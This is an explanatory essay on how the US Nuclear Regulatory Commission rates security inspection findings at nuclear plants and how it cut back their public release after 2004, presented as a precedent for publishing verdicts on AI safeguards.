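# Withheld security inspection findings at US nuclear plants, and the lesson for verdicts on AI safeguards

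## How nuclear plant security is inspected and rated

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear power plants and inspects them for safety against accidents and security against attack. Its inspectors check the fences, alarms, guards and computer systems that protect each plant, and grade failures by colour according to how serious they are. Since August 2004 the public has seen little of the security inspections. People can find out whether a plant has a security failure above the lowest grade, but not what the failure was. The NRC, the industry's critics and members of Congress have argued for two decades over how useful a rating is without the findings behind it. AI developers and government testers now publish verdicts of a similar form on the safeguards of advanced AI models, and the nuclear case is a precedent for this practice with a long record.

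### The regulator and the Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC licenses the companies that run the plants and calls them licensees. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, it can cite a licensee for a violation, fine it, or change, suspend or revoke its licence. Since 2000 it has supervised operating plants day to day through the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP). The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes the process as it stood before a round of changes in 2026.

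The ROP divides a plant's performance into seven areas, or cornerstones. Six concern safety: the events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit one, the barriers that hold radioactive material in, emergency preparedness, and the radiation exposure of workers and of the public. The seventh is security, which older documents call physical protection. Three "cross-cutting" areas can affect any of the seven: human performance, how well the plant finds and fixes its own problems, and its staff's willingness to raise safety concerns.

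The NRC judges each cornerstone on performance indicators and inspection findings. Performance indicators are statistics that licensees report every quarter, and fixed thresholds convert each number into a colour. NRC inspectors check that the data are accurate and complete. Security now has a single indicator, the availability of the plant's intrusion detection systems, which partly reflects how well the licensee maintains its sensors. The rest of the security rating depends on inspection findings. Inspectors review access to the plant, guards' searches of people and vehicles, alarms and other equipment, guard training, drug and alcohol testing, cybersecurity, the accounting of nuclear material, and the strategy for defending the site.

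### The attacker a plant must be able to stop

The NRC requires a nuclear plant to be able to defeat a design basis threat, which is an attacker with specified characteristics, equipment and tactics. The plant does not have to withstand every conceivable assault. For a power plant, the attacker's aim is radiological sabotage, meaning damage that could release radiation. The NRC withholds the details from the public because anyone who knew exactly what a plant had prepared for could plan a stronger attack.

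Most vital functions at a nuclear reactor have backups, so wrecking one pump seldom leads to disaster. Guards therefore protect "target sets". A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The guards succeed if they preserve at least one element of each set.

Every three years the NRC has tested a plant's whole defence at once in a force-on-force inspection. Inspectors begin by walking the site, counting the defenders and noting where they stand. They then play out attacks on a mock-up of the plant in tabletop drills. They use what they learn to write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points they suspect, with technical help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. Later, a mock adversary force carries out the scenarios, normally in two exercises, and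 tries to reach enough safety equipment that destroying it would cause a radioactive release. Electronic gear simulates weapons and explosives. During an exercise, one guard force fights the mock attackers while another continues to guard the plant.

The NRC sorts the results into four categories:

- **Effective**: the licensee carried out its protective strategy in line with its approved plans and the rules.
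- **Marginal**: the guards saved every complete target set, but did not stop the attackers before they had simulated the loss of part of one.
- **Ineffective**: the licensee did not show that it could carry out its strategy as the plans and rules require.
- **Indeterminate**: some anomaly skewed the exercise so badly that nobody can call the result.

The NRC rates an exercise "effective" if the guards faithfully carry out the site's plan, which is not quite the same as defeating the attackers. Its example of an "indeterminate" exercise is one in which the guards neutralise the attackers by methods that the site's strategy did not anticipate or that conflict with their training.

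When an exercise exposes a serious deficiency, the licensee puts compensatory measures in place. These are temporary protections, such as a guard posted beside a broken alarm, that remain until the licensee has worked out and completed a permanent repair. The original weakness still exists until then.

### One finding, from discovery to response

Suppose an inspector finds a paper copy of a plant's physical security plan on a desk in an office on company land, outside the fenced "protected area" around the reactor. The inspector must first establish that this is a performance deficiency, meaning that the licensee failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. If it is not, it gets no colour rating and does not count as a finding.

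Two safety inspection reports on a plant in Vernon, Vermont, show roughly where the line between minor and more-than-minor findings falls. In the NRC's *Vermont Yankee* (2002), a backup valve had failed without the control-room operators noticing. Inspectors called this more than minor because the operators would have had to shut the reactor down by hand if the main valve had also failed. In a later report, also titled *Vermont Yankee*, Anderson (2002) treated errors in a control-room drawing as minor. The errors had gone uncorrected for nine months, but they had not affected the purposes of the cornerstones concerned.

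A security deficiency that passes this screen goes through a decision tree. The steps described here come from a draft revision of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors*, which may differ in detail from the version in force. For the security plan on the desk, the inspector first checks the type of document, then where it lay. Security plans are on the list of sensitive types; most less sensitive papers would rate Green at once. The finding rates Green if the plan was inside the protected area. It rates White if the plan was in a place open to the public, unless it was in transit with some protection. If the plan was on company land outside the protected area but not open to the public, the rating depends on who could get into the room, whether a casual observer would have noticed the document, and how long it lay there.

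| Longest time unattended that still rates Green | In plain view | Out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled room, known users, entry records | 14 days | 30 days |
| No such control | 1 hour | 96 hours |

Leaving the information on a desk in an uncontrolled office for two hours therefore rates White, while leaving it in a drawer in the same office for three days rates Green. White is the highest rating possible under this tree. If somebody obtained the information, the NRC would deal with that in parallel under its enforcement policy.

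Other deficiencies have their own decision trees. Missing nuclear fuel rates Green if the licensee finds it within seven days in an approved storage place, White if it turns up later or somewhere else, and Yellow if further searching looks hopeless. For an unguarded opening such as a tunnel or a large pipe, inspectors count the barriers and detection systems that an intruder would still have to defeat before reaching a complete target set. A steel door with an alarm counts as one. Deficiencies that fit none of the specific trees go through a general flowchart, based on how likely an attacker would be to notice and exploit the weakness and how that would affect the plant's protection. Inspectors may not combine several deficiencies into one more serious finding. If a single finding has several examples, the worst one determines its colour.

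Safety and security findings use the same colours: Green for very low significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. According to a blog post by Lara Uselding, an NRC public affairs officer, the inspector first proposes a tentative colour. A Green finding may need no further analysis, but anything higher gets a detailed assessment, which can involve the agency's risk experts and a discussion with the plant's operator. In her safety examples, one loose bolt out of ten on a valve might be Green, a failed fan belt on an emergency generator was White, and seals too poor to keep floodwater away from electrical equipment were Yellow. Most findings are Green; she counted 428 for 2015, against 13 White and two Yellow.

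The NRC takes no further action on a Green security finding once the licensee has corrected the deficiency. Findings of White or above count in the action matrix, a table the NRC uses to assign each plant to a column based on its combined findings and indicators. The NRC's response gets stronger from one column to the next, from supplemental inspections up to an order to shut down. According to Uselding, a Red finding puts a plant in the highest category of oversight and brings thousands of extra hours of inspection.

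The colour of a finding and the result of an exercise are separate judgements, and they can seem inconsistent. Every exercise that the NRC rated ineffective between 2018 and 2025 led to a Green finding.

Some violations fall outside the colour scheme, so a count of colours alone misses them. If a violation was wilful, had actual consequences or interfered with the NRC's oversight, the agency can give it a severity level instead. The levels run from I, for serious consequences or the potential for them, to IV, for violations that are more than minor but had little or no potential to do harm.

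### From classified to public

Four categories govern who may read the results. Classified information is the strictest, in the usual grades of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

The next level down is Safeguards Information, a legal category specific to the nuclear field and unrelated to the safeguards on AI models. It is unclassified, but Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to prohibit its unauthorised disclosure. The NRC's 2008 background paper *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* lists what belongs in this category: a plant's security plan, the layout of its alarms, the location of vital equipment, and the size, weapons and response times of its guard force. Section 147 also requires the NRC to apply the minimum restrictions it needs, and only to information whose release could reasonably be expected to have a significant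 effect by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

Most of the inspection findings that the NRC withholds belong to the third category, security-related information. After September 2001 the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, decided to withhold information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists in planning or carrying out an attack. This test covers much more than the one in the Act, because a detail can be of some use to an attacker without making an attack significantly more likely. The yearly report to Congress gives the details of each finding from 2025 in a non-public enclosure marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information".

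Everything else is public, at least in principle. The NRC's regulations make disclosure of its final records the rule, and withholding needs an exemption.

### What the public could read before 2004

Until the attacks of September 2001, the third category rarely applied. According to the NRC's 2008 paper, almost all information about security inspections and their results was public, except material with specific legal protection. Anyone could look up a plant on the agency's website, read short summaries of its security findings beside its safety findings, and compare it with other plants.

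The security cornerstone then had three performance indicators, which covered fitness for duty (including drug and alcohol testing), personnel screening, and the performance of security equipment around the protected area. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, kept copies of the web tables and attached two of them to comments it sent to the NRC (UCS 2008). One table listed the three security indicators alongside 15 for safety. Most reactors were Green on every indicator, but both units of the LaSalle plant had a White in security. (UCS dated this table to the second quarter of 2002, though its printed heading gives 2000.) The other table, for the third quarter of 2002, gave the colour of each reactor's most serious finding in each cornerstone over the previous four quarters.

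Full inspection reports were also public, and some contained details that are surprising by later standards. According to the NRC's May 2002 report on Vermont Yankee, an inspector observed tests of the metal detectors, explosives detectors and X-ray machines on 26 March, watched two vehicle searches the next day, and interviewed five supervisors about how to recognise aberrant behaviour in staff. The report that Anderson approved that November described how inspectors checked the plant's response when the national threat level rose to "orange". Neither inspection produced a significant security finding, so the public learned from these reports mainly what the NRC had examined and when.

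### The Yellow finding at Vermont Yankee

The same plant did have a serious security finding that the public could follow from the exercise to the rating. From 20 to 23 August 2001, an NRC team ran an Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation there, the force-on-force inspection of the time. It included tabletop drills, checks of tactical training and shooting, and four mock attacks. The tabletop drills pointed to weaknesses in the guards' response plans, and two of the mock attacks confirmed them.

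The licensee took compensatory measures immediately. That November, the NRC (2001) wrote to Vermont's governor, Howard Dean, that one of its security specialists had verified the measures on 27 September. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, told Dean that none of the defects was too serious for the plant to deal with promptly at the time of the inspection. He added that such exercises are deliberately aggressive because they are meant to find weaknesses.

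The dispute over the finding's colour took place mostly in private. The Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation (2002) answered the inspection report on 14 January in a letter marked "Safeguards Information", and four days later it argued its case to the NRC at a closed conference. The public learned the outline of the dispute on 25 March, when the NRC (2002) announced in a news release that the finding was Yellow. The company had objected that its two failures were inconclusive because artificial features of the drills had affected the outcome. In today's terms, it was asking the NRC to treat those exercises as indeterminate.

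Hubert Miller, the NRC's regional administrator, conceded that the artificialities and the exercise controllers' decisions might have had some influence, but wrote that rerunning the exercises would not be practical. The tabletop drills had already identified the vulnerabilities, and he thought the mock attacks were good enough to confirm them. The NRC chose Yellow because the weaknesses were "generally predictable, repeatable and indicative of a broad programmatic problem". More inspections would follow, and the company had ten days to appeal.

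The NRC also said in the release that inspectors had found the plant's security programme sound before they left the site, which is slightly at odds with that judgement. The inspectors presumably meant sound with the compensatory measures in place, since the longer-term improvements had only begun.

The website showed only a Yellow in the rightmost column of the findings table and a short entry behind it. The entry listed "response strategy weaknesses" without describing them, and said that an NRC specialist had confirmed that the plant was maintaining its compensatory measures. UCS saw this as proof that the old system worked, because the entry identified an area of concern without revealing its precise nature, and even an attacker who guessed the weakness correctly would have found a gap that the plant had already covered. That last claim depends on how well the compensatory measures worked,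 which readers of the entry could not check.

From the news release and the website, a resident of Vernon could still learn when the test took place, how many of the mock attacks exposed the problem, why the NRC thought it serious, what the company said in its defence, and that somebody had checked the interim fix. The guards' mistakes were kept secret as Safeguards Information. In August 2004 the NRC withdrew all its security inspection and assessment results from public view, including the colour ratings.

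## What the NRC stopped publishing in 2004 and what it has released since

In August 2004, the NRC removed security ratings from its website for the second time. It had taken the site down after the September 2001 attacks, then restored the ratings once its staff had reviewed them. After the second removal, it restored only parts of the information, over about eight years, and the public can still see less than it could in 2002.

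| Date | What the NRC did | What the public could see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2001 | Took its website down | No ratings for a time |
| 2002 | Restored the ratings after a review | Each plant's security colours, with a short entry on each finding |
| August 2004 | Stopped publishing security results | Old results up to March 2004, and no new ones |
| From 2005 | Had to report to Congress every year, by law | Nationwide results, without details of individual plants |
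| May 2006 | Began releasing cover letters | Whether an inspection at a named plant had produced findings |
| By November 2008 | Gave a two-way rating | Whether the findings were Green or greater-than-Green |
| July 2012 | Put security back in the main action matrix | The two-way rating beside the plant's safety ratings |

### The website after September 2001

UCS wrote in 2008 that the NRC had removed its website, including the ROP pages, in October 2002, but the correct year is almost certainly 2001. The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2004-0336* (2005), an index to internal records released under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2005, lists a note of 14 December 2001 informing the Commission of staff plans to restore the ROP pages, and an e-mail of 14 January 2002 about posting them on the public site. Both predate the removal date that UCS gave. One of the tables attached to the UCS comments was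 last modified on 1 April 2002, which suggests that the pages were running again by that spring.

According to UCS, people developing the ROP around 1999 discussed at length whether a saboteur could learn too much from published security ratings, and they concluded that the indicators and short descriptions posed no undue risk. After the attacks, the NRC staff reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion. Anyone could then look up a plant's security colours again, which is why the Yellow finding at Vermont Yankee appeared on the NRC's website in 2002.

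The general rule for withholding documents was also fairly demanding at that time. The criteria of spring 2002 called for withholding information if its release would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit" in a potential attack. Luis Reyes, who headed the NRC's staff as executive director for operations, later summarised the criteria this way for the Commission in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (2004).

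### The Commission's direction of March 2004

The question had come up again by 10 November 2003, when Nils Diaz, by then the NRC's chairman, sent the staff a memorandum on the transparency of security under the ROP, according to the index of released records. The staff replied on 5 February 2004 with six options. *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (Reyes, 2006) describes them as ranging from the process in place before the attacks to removing security from the ROP and withholding everything.

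The Commission answered on 29 March 2004 in a staff requirements memorandum, the document it uses to instruct its staff. It kept security in the Reactor Oversight Process, so inspectors would continue to rate findings by colour, but it told the staff not to publish any of the results. It also told them to devise a separate process for deciding how the NRC should respond to security findings. The Commission asked for a classified report to Congress on force-on-force exercises, with an unclassified version for the public that revealed nothing about individual sites.

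On 7 May, after the March decision, the Commission changed its general rule on withholding, replacing the "clear and significant benefit" test with the broader test of usefulness to an attacker. The March decision therefore cannot have been a routine application of the new test. But the order may not mean much, because commissioners had been voting on the wider guidance since October 2003 and must have had both questions in mind.

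### What disappeared in August 2004

The NRC announced the policy on 4 August 2004, the same day it held a public meeting on nuclear security. *Summary of Public Meeting on Security Matters* (NRC, 2004) lists the problems of releasing security information among the subjects. In a revised news release on 13 September (NRC, 2004), Diaz said the Commission had "deliberated for many months" over how to balance openness against the risk of misuse. Inspections would continue, but the NRC would no longer make the results public "upon issuance". It would review each Freedom of Information request individually and expected to withhold any information that could do harm. State officials, local police and other federal agencies would still receive the information they needed.

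In August, Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, had sent the NRC six questions about the change. Glenn Tracy, who directed the NRC's Division of Nuclear Security, answered them on 19 November 2004. His letter, which is more specific than the news release, said the website would keep all security results through the first quarter of 2004 and show none after that. Tracy wrote that the older results were already in circulation, and that their age and the repairs made since then should have made them less useful to an attacker.

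As a result, the security pages stayed online but were no longer updated. In 2005, a resident near a plant could still read about a Yellow finding from 2002 but could not find out whether the plant had received another in 2005. UCS noted in 2008 that the Vermont Yankee entry was still in the NRC's online archive.

The NRC withheld more than the ratings. Tracy mentioned that it had also removed some inspection manual chapters and other general guidance for inspectors. Reyes's 2006 paper gives a fuller account of what the public could no longer see:

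- the findings themselves, their colours and the security indicator data
- the schedule of planned security inspections
- the manual chapters, procedures and temporary instructions that inspectors followed
- any discussion of security in the NRC's periodic letters assessing a plant, or at the yearly public meeting about it

The loss of the meetings and procedures affected both people who wanted to influence the rules and people who wanted to check on their local plant. Before the attacks, the NRC held public meetings on security nearly every month, and UCS's David Lochbaum and Edwin Lyman, then at the Nuclear Control Institute, regularly attended them. UCS complained that since the 2004 decision the public had been unable to take part in any ROP discussions of security. The NRC did hold some public meetings on security in these years, including two that Reyes mentioned in 2006, and participants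 told the staff they were dissatisfied with how little they could learn about plants' performance.

The withheld results were neither classified nor Safeguards Information, so the NRC relied on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. That made the decision awkward to challenge. As Tracy described the process, a person had to request the records, be refused, and exhaust an appeal within the agency before going to court.

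Officials in some states kept much better access. Diaz wrote to state governors on 28 May 2004, more than two months before the public announcement, and the NRC kept sending security inspection reports to "affected" states. These were the state where a plant stood, any state its ten-mile emergency planning zone reached into, and any state that had agreed to help respond to an attack.

In 2008 UCS claimed that the Commission had never publicly explained the change. This was slightly overstated, since the September release and Tracy's letter both gave a general reason, and in March 2005 the NRC released the staff's options paper, the Commission's memorandum and the record of the commissioners' votes. UCS had a stronger point when it asked what had changed since the review that put the ratings back online. Tracy answered that the NRC had come to see "in hindsight" that much of what it used to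 publish could help an attacker, but he did not point to any particular entry or to anything learned since 2002.

### The November 2004 memorandum on other plant documents

Another decision from the same autumn is easy to confuse with this one. On 19 October 2004 Reyes sent the Commission his proposed guidance on sensitive unclassified documents (SECY-04-0191). The Commission issued its memorandum on the proposal on 9 November, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2004*. In the meantime, on 25 October, the NRC (2004) had suspended its whole online library for a further security review, and in November it began restoring documents in stages.

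The guidance dealt mainly with documents about how a plant is built and run, such as engineering and licensing papers. Reyes distinguished these from the security information in the ROP. He asked staff to weigh five things before withholding a document:

- which threats the withholding might hinder
- how much harm an attack could do
- whether the plant's own security programme already protected the equipment described
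- whether the same information was available elsewhere
- whether other holders of the document would also keep it private

Reyes doubted that secrecy would help much in some of these cases. He wrote that withholding a fact that appears in textbooks could make the NRC less open without hindering anyone. Tight restrictions on design information could even make a plant less safe if they led its staff to share less with one another. He suggested that it might sometimes be better to accept that the information was public and adjust the plant's defences accordingly.

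None of this brought security ratings back, but the staff drew on the framework in 2006 when they considered which inspection results they could safely release.

### The annual report to Congress

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the report that the Commission had asked for in March 2004 a legal requirement. Section 651(a) added Section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act, requiring the NRC to report to Congress each year on every force-on-force exercise and any relevant corrective action. The NRC's chairman explained to Senator Barbara Boxer in June 2009 that the agency must submit two versions, one containing Safeguards Information and one unclassified. The public gets the unclassified version.

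This restored a view of the industry as a whole. Readers could find out how many force-on-force inspections the NRC had carried out and how many findings they had produced, but not at which plants. Trends could also be hard to see. UCS pointed out that the report for 2007 combined three years of exercises into one figure, and asked for yearly totals as well.

The figures were also published late and were sometimes hard to find. The chairman sent Boxer the report for 2008 on 30 June 2009, and the public edition, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2009), came out in July. An exercise held in January 2008 would have entered the public count about eighteen months later. The report for 2007 was dated July 2008, but UCS could not find it on the NRC's website on 4 September. The site listed the previous edition among staff publications rather than on its security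 pages.

### Cover letters from 2006

In August 2005 the Commission asked its staff how the NRC could be more open about security inspections, and in particular whether it could publish inspection reports once a plant had completed its long-term repairs. Reyes replied in February 2006 with three options.

The first option was to leave things as they were. The second, which came in two versions, was to publish the cover letter of each inspection report and withhold the report itself. In the more guarded version, the letter would name the site and date and state that the plant complied with the rules when the inspectors left, while the NRC "neither confirms nor denies" that they had found any deficiencies. In the other, the letter would disclose whether there were findings and which area of security they concerned, such as access control. It would add that the plant had promptly corrected the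 deficiencies or compensated for them. The third option was to publish redacted inspection reports, but only after NRC inspectors had verified the permanent repairs.

Reyes recommended the second version of the cover letter. The NRC expected to issue about 160 security inspection reports a year, and he estimated that releasing these letters would take the equivalent of one extra full-time employee, compared with about six for redacting whole reports. He also thought a redacted report would contain little of value, since the paragraph describing a weakness would probably have to be removed. Another disadvantage, in his view, was that readers might still use redacted reports to track a plant's record in particular areas over time. He acknowledged that the guarded version of the letter would give "little to no information" about how well a plant was performing.

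He recommended an exception under which the NRC would also withhold the cover letter if an attacker could still exploit a weakness that the plant had covered only with an interim measure. The public would not learn of the inspection until the plant had made a permanent repair and the NRC had checked it. So the most serious weaknesses might take the longest to become public, and a missing letter could mean either a serious problem or no inspection.

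The Commission had approved the staff's recommendation by early April 2006 (Smith, 2006, *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released*). The NRC made the letters public from May (NRC, *Domestic Safeguards Oversight*). Members of the public could now learn when inspectors had visited a named plant and whether they had found anything wrong.

The letters seem to have been less informative than the version Reyes had recommended. In July 2008 the NRC said they included the inspection dates, whether there was a finding, and whether any finding involved a cross-cutting area such as human performance. It did not mention the area of security concerned, which the staff proposed adding that November. The NRC also referred to public letters for "the majority" of security inspections, which suggests that it was still withholding some letters.

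Plants differed in how much of their own security correspondence they made public. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked its licensees five questions about their guards' attentiveness on duty, and UCS compared the answers. Exelon, which ran several plants, and the Fermi 2 plant released their full responses. Callaway and South Texas released part of theirs, Vermont Yankee and Indian Point released only the cover letter, and the Tennessee Valley Authority released nothing. How much a resident could read therefore depended partly on which company owned the local plant.

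### The three options of 2008

In 2008 the NRC reconsidered how open to be about plant security. It asked for written comments, held four public meetings, and contacted advocacy groups and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. R. W. Borchardt, who had succeeded Reyes, then presented three options to the Commission in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt, 2008; SECY-08-0185). He reported that members of the public most wanted to know how well a plant's security performed overall and in force-on-force exercises. Some complained that they heard about security at their local plant only through the news or "rumor mill".

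By then the NRC already disclosed whether findings were Green or greater-than-Green. Option 1 was to stop there.

Option 2 would have gone much further. Each cover letter would give a finding's exact colour, its security area, and whether it came from a force-on-force exercise. The five possible areas were the physical protection system, access authorisation, access control, the response to an attack, and the accounting of nuclear material. The yearly report to Congress would name the plants that had findings. The website would show each plant's place in the security action matrix and its score on the one remaining security indicator, the NRC having dropped the other two in July 2008. The NRC would also publish the procedure inspectors used to choose a colour. It would combine its safety and security letters and meetings for each plant, but keep the two action matrices separate.

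Option 3 added a single matrix for safety and security, and the release of inspection procedures and redacted inspection reports. Borchardt thought this would add little openness because the sensitive parts would stay hidden. He estimated it would take about three full-time staff for a year to set up the system, and three each year after that to redact reports. Option 2 needed no additional money. He recommended Option 2 as a first step and Option 3 as a longer-term goal. He considered both compatible with the staff's conditions for releasing information without helping an attacker.

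The Commission issued its memorandum on the paper on 21 January 2009, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2008*. The NRC's later practice shows that important parts of Option 2 did not take effect. When it revised its manual chapter on security assessment in April 2009, it made only editorial changes. In March 2012 the NRC (2012) presented a single assessment letter for safety and security as something new. It also confirmed that details of all security deficiencies would remain private under its current policy, and that it would not publish the exact colour of anything above Green. Either the Commission had rejected these proposals or the staff had not carried them out.

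### A separate action matrix, and the merger of 2012

The NRC did adopt one part of Option 3 about three and a half years after that memorandum, when it abolished the separate action matrix for security on 1 July 2012.

The Commission ordered a separate matrix for security findings in March 2004, and the NRC issued the first manual chapter for it in August 2005, although an NRC blog entry reposted by Kearney (2012) dates the separation to "shortly after" September 2001. According to that entry, the separation was meant to limit the chance that anyone could "extrapolate" weaknesses in a plant's protection. The main matrix was public, so if the NRC moved a plant with good safety ratings into a column with closer oversight, readers could work out that the reason was security. Keeping security findings in a separate matrix prevented this.

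Assessing safety and security separately made the NRC's own work harder. A plant with one White finding in safety and another in security appeared in two tables, each showing a single White. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Security Assessment Program* (2012) said that separate assessments could constrain the agency's response, and that a single matrix would give a more accurate picture of the whole plant. In 2008, Borchardt had complained that the staff got little benefit from running separate letters, meetings and self-assessments. He added that withholding this information had prevented the public from taking an effective part in security oversight.

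The staff proposed the merger in June 2011. The Commission approved it on 20 July, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2011 Commission Papers*. From August 2012 the public website was to show all seven cornerstones together again. Findings of very low significance would appear as "green", and White, Yellow and Red findings would all appear as "blue". Inside the agency, each finding kept its actual colour, which now counted towards the plant's place in the main matrix.

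### What the NRC publishes now

For an individual plant, the main public sources are the inspection cover letters and the summary of ratings on the NRC's website. A cover letter identifies the plant and the inspection and discloses whether there were findings. The public rating shows whether a finding was Green or greater-than-Green. The NRC withholds the inspection report that would explain the rating, as well as the detailed instructions for security inspectors. As of its last review in August 2020, the agency's *Domestic Safeguards Oversight* page still directed readers looking for the assessment rules to the manual chapter that the NRC had stopped using in 2012.

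The NRC's yearly report to Congress covers the industry as a whole. The public version gives the total numbers of inspections and findings, and a non-public enclosure gives members of Congress the details of each finding.

If a plant today received a Yellow finding like the one at Vermont Yankee, its neighbours would learn that it had a security finding above Green, but not the finding's colour, the number of failed exercises, the company's objections or the NRC's answer to them. They might also have to wait, because under the exception that Reyes proposed in 2006, the NRC could have withheld even the cover letter until Vermont Yankee had completed its longer-term improvements.

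## The case for withholding

The NRC never published a full defence of its 2004 decision. Its reasons are scattered across a news release, a letter to Public Citizen and several papers on how to handle documents, but the argument is fairly simple. Security inspections test the guards, fences and alarms that a plant relies on to stop an attack, and an attacker choosing among dozens of plants would like to know which of them had done badly. Publishing a result is also irreversible, while withholding it leaves the NRC free to publish later.

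### The threat after 2001

In the NRC's September 2004 news release, Diaz presented the decision as part of the agency's responsibility for public health and safety. Replying to Public Citizen that November, Tracy (2004) warned that much of the older material "could reasonably aid those who seek to do us harm". He added that NRC staff consult other federal agencies, including the intelligence community, about what might pose a threat.

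Outsiders can hardly rebut that last point. If an intelligence agency had told the NRC how attackers choose their targets, the NRC could not have said so in a letter to a consumer group. But that also means nobody outside could tell whether the NRC was acting on good information or was merely nervous.

The timing gives the NRC some support. According to the NRC's 2004 account of its security work, it had toughened the design basis threat in April 2003 and was reviewing nearly 200 revised security plans. It expected plants to have almost all of them in place by 29 October 2004. So in August many plants were still upgrading their defences, and a run of poor ratings could have shown an attacker where the work was going badly. This is probably the best reason for acting when the NRC did, though the NRC does not seem to have made the argument itself.

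UCS read the timing differently and thought the commissioners most likely feared bad press. The NRC was about to resume full-scale force-on-force exercises, which the mock attackers had often won before 2001. UCS offered no direct evidence, and its suspicion fits poorly with the Commission's order, in the same March memorandum, for a public report on the exercises. But a report without plant names would still spare individual companies embarrassment.

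In October 2004, Reyes said inspection results deserved special treatment because a plant's security programme is its primary protection against attack. Inspection reports and performance assessments could give an attacker insights into that programme even if they contained no Safeguards Information. He was more lenient about news that safety equipment was out of service, which the NRC usually just delayed until the condition had passed. He gave no date after which a security finding would become harmless.

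UCS argued that, since a plant must correct or compensate for every security finding immediately, the NRC must think the interim measures were worth very little if it was still afraid to publish. But Reyes's wording suggests that even a repaired fault can reveal something about how well a plant trains and manages its guards.

### Two tests for withholding

Until May 2004 the NRC had a narrower rule. William Travers, Reyes's predecessor, proposed it in an April 2002 memorandum, which Reyes (2006) attached to *Review of NRC's Handling of Sensitive Unclassified Information Following September 11, 2001*. The staff could withhold information only if it would give an attacker a clear and significant benefit. They would release anything general or of marginal relevance. They also had to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against the benefits, and release the information if it was unclear which were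 greater.

Travers listed five kinds of sensitive material:

- plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault, such as drawings of where safety equipment stands
- weaknesses that would clearly be useful to terrorists, including details of security measures and access controls
- construction details such as the thickness of walls
- information that would clearly help someone breach key barriers
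- the current status of equipment, if an attacker could use it to find a vulnerability

The commissioners knew how much depended on the word "clearly". When the Commission's secretary passed on their approval that May, she asked the NRC's lawyers to monitor phrases such as "clearly would" and "could be expected to" (Vietti-Cook, 2002, *Staff Requirements*).

In July 2003 the staff proposed clarifications to the 2002 criteria. Diaz voted against them in *Comments of Chairman Diaz on COMSECY-03-0036* and asked for a lower threshold, either "could be useful" or "could reasonably be expected". Commissioner McGaffigan also wanted a stricter rule, and Commissioner Merrifield responded to both in *Commissioner Merrifield's Supplemental Comments on COMSECY-03-0036*. The Commission sided with Diaz on 7 May 2004 and adopted the "could reasonably be expected to be useful" test.

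A corrected force-on-force finding shows the difference between the NRC's 2002 and 2004 tests. Travers reported in 2002 that the NRC had put performance indicators, inspection findings and corrected exercise findings back on public view because they attracted so much interest. The website's entry on Vermont Yankee gives a Yellow rating and the phrase "response strategy weaknesses". It leaves out what the guards did wrong and reports that compensatory measures are in place, so it gives an attacker no clear and significant benefit, and the NRC published it under the 2002 test. But it could reasonably be useful to someone deciding which plant to study first, so the NRC would have withheld it under the 2004 test.

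The new test did not make the NRC stricter about everything, however.

| Information | Under the 2002 test | Under the 2004 test |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed drawings of where equipment stands | Withhold | Withhold |
| Security indicators and corrected exercise findings | Publish | Withhold |
| Studies of which safety systems matter most | Withhold at least in part | Usually publish |

Reyes saw little benefit in hiding which systems mattered most, because anyone could find that in open literature. He even expected to release documents showing which combinations of failures would damage a reactor core, since these were already public. Such combinations are much like target sets, so a reader could learn roughly what an attacker would have to destroy at a plant, though not its exact location. Yet the NRC refused to disclose whether the guards had received a Green or a White finding.

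A defender of the lower threshold can argue that attackers build plans out of small advantages, and that an official reading a single document cannot foresee which of them will matter. But nearly any fact about a plant could be useful to somebody. Cyr and Reyes (2005), in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*, gave the example of evacuation routes, which terrorists could use, although an emergency plan may fail if the public does not know them. They proposed to keep weighing the harm of release against its public benefit, case by case. Reyes had already admitted in 2004 that this involves subjective judgement. He called withholding design information a "hurdle" and said its effectiveness depends on the attacker's sophistication.

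Officials who have to make such judgements quickly may withhold everything. Lochbaum (2015) described in *NRC Restores Public Access to Information* how the NRC had for nearly a decade withheld every document that plant owners sent it about fire protection and emergency planning. This probably happened because Reyes, in his 2004 guidance, told staff to file such documents as non-public on arrival and review them for release only on request, although he expected most of them to contain nothing sensitive.

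### Harmless facts in combination

A fact that is useless by itself may still help an attacker who already has others. Lawyers call this the "mosaic" or compilation argument. The Commission disagreed with the National Academy of Sciences over the public version of a study of spent fuel, and in March 2005 it set up a task force and asked how far this argument could justify withholding information. Karen Cyr, the NRC's general counsel, and Reyes submitted the answer that May.

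Suppose the NRC publishes the date of an inspection at a named plant and a rating above Green. Local contractors see a notice asking for bids on new fencing. A newspaper reports that guards are working overtime until the spring. None of these describes a weakness, but together they suggest which part of the defences failed and when the repair will be finished. Until 2012, the NRC kept a separate action matrix for security, which was meant to prevent the same kind of inference from a plant's published ratings.

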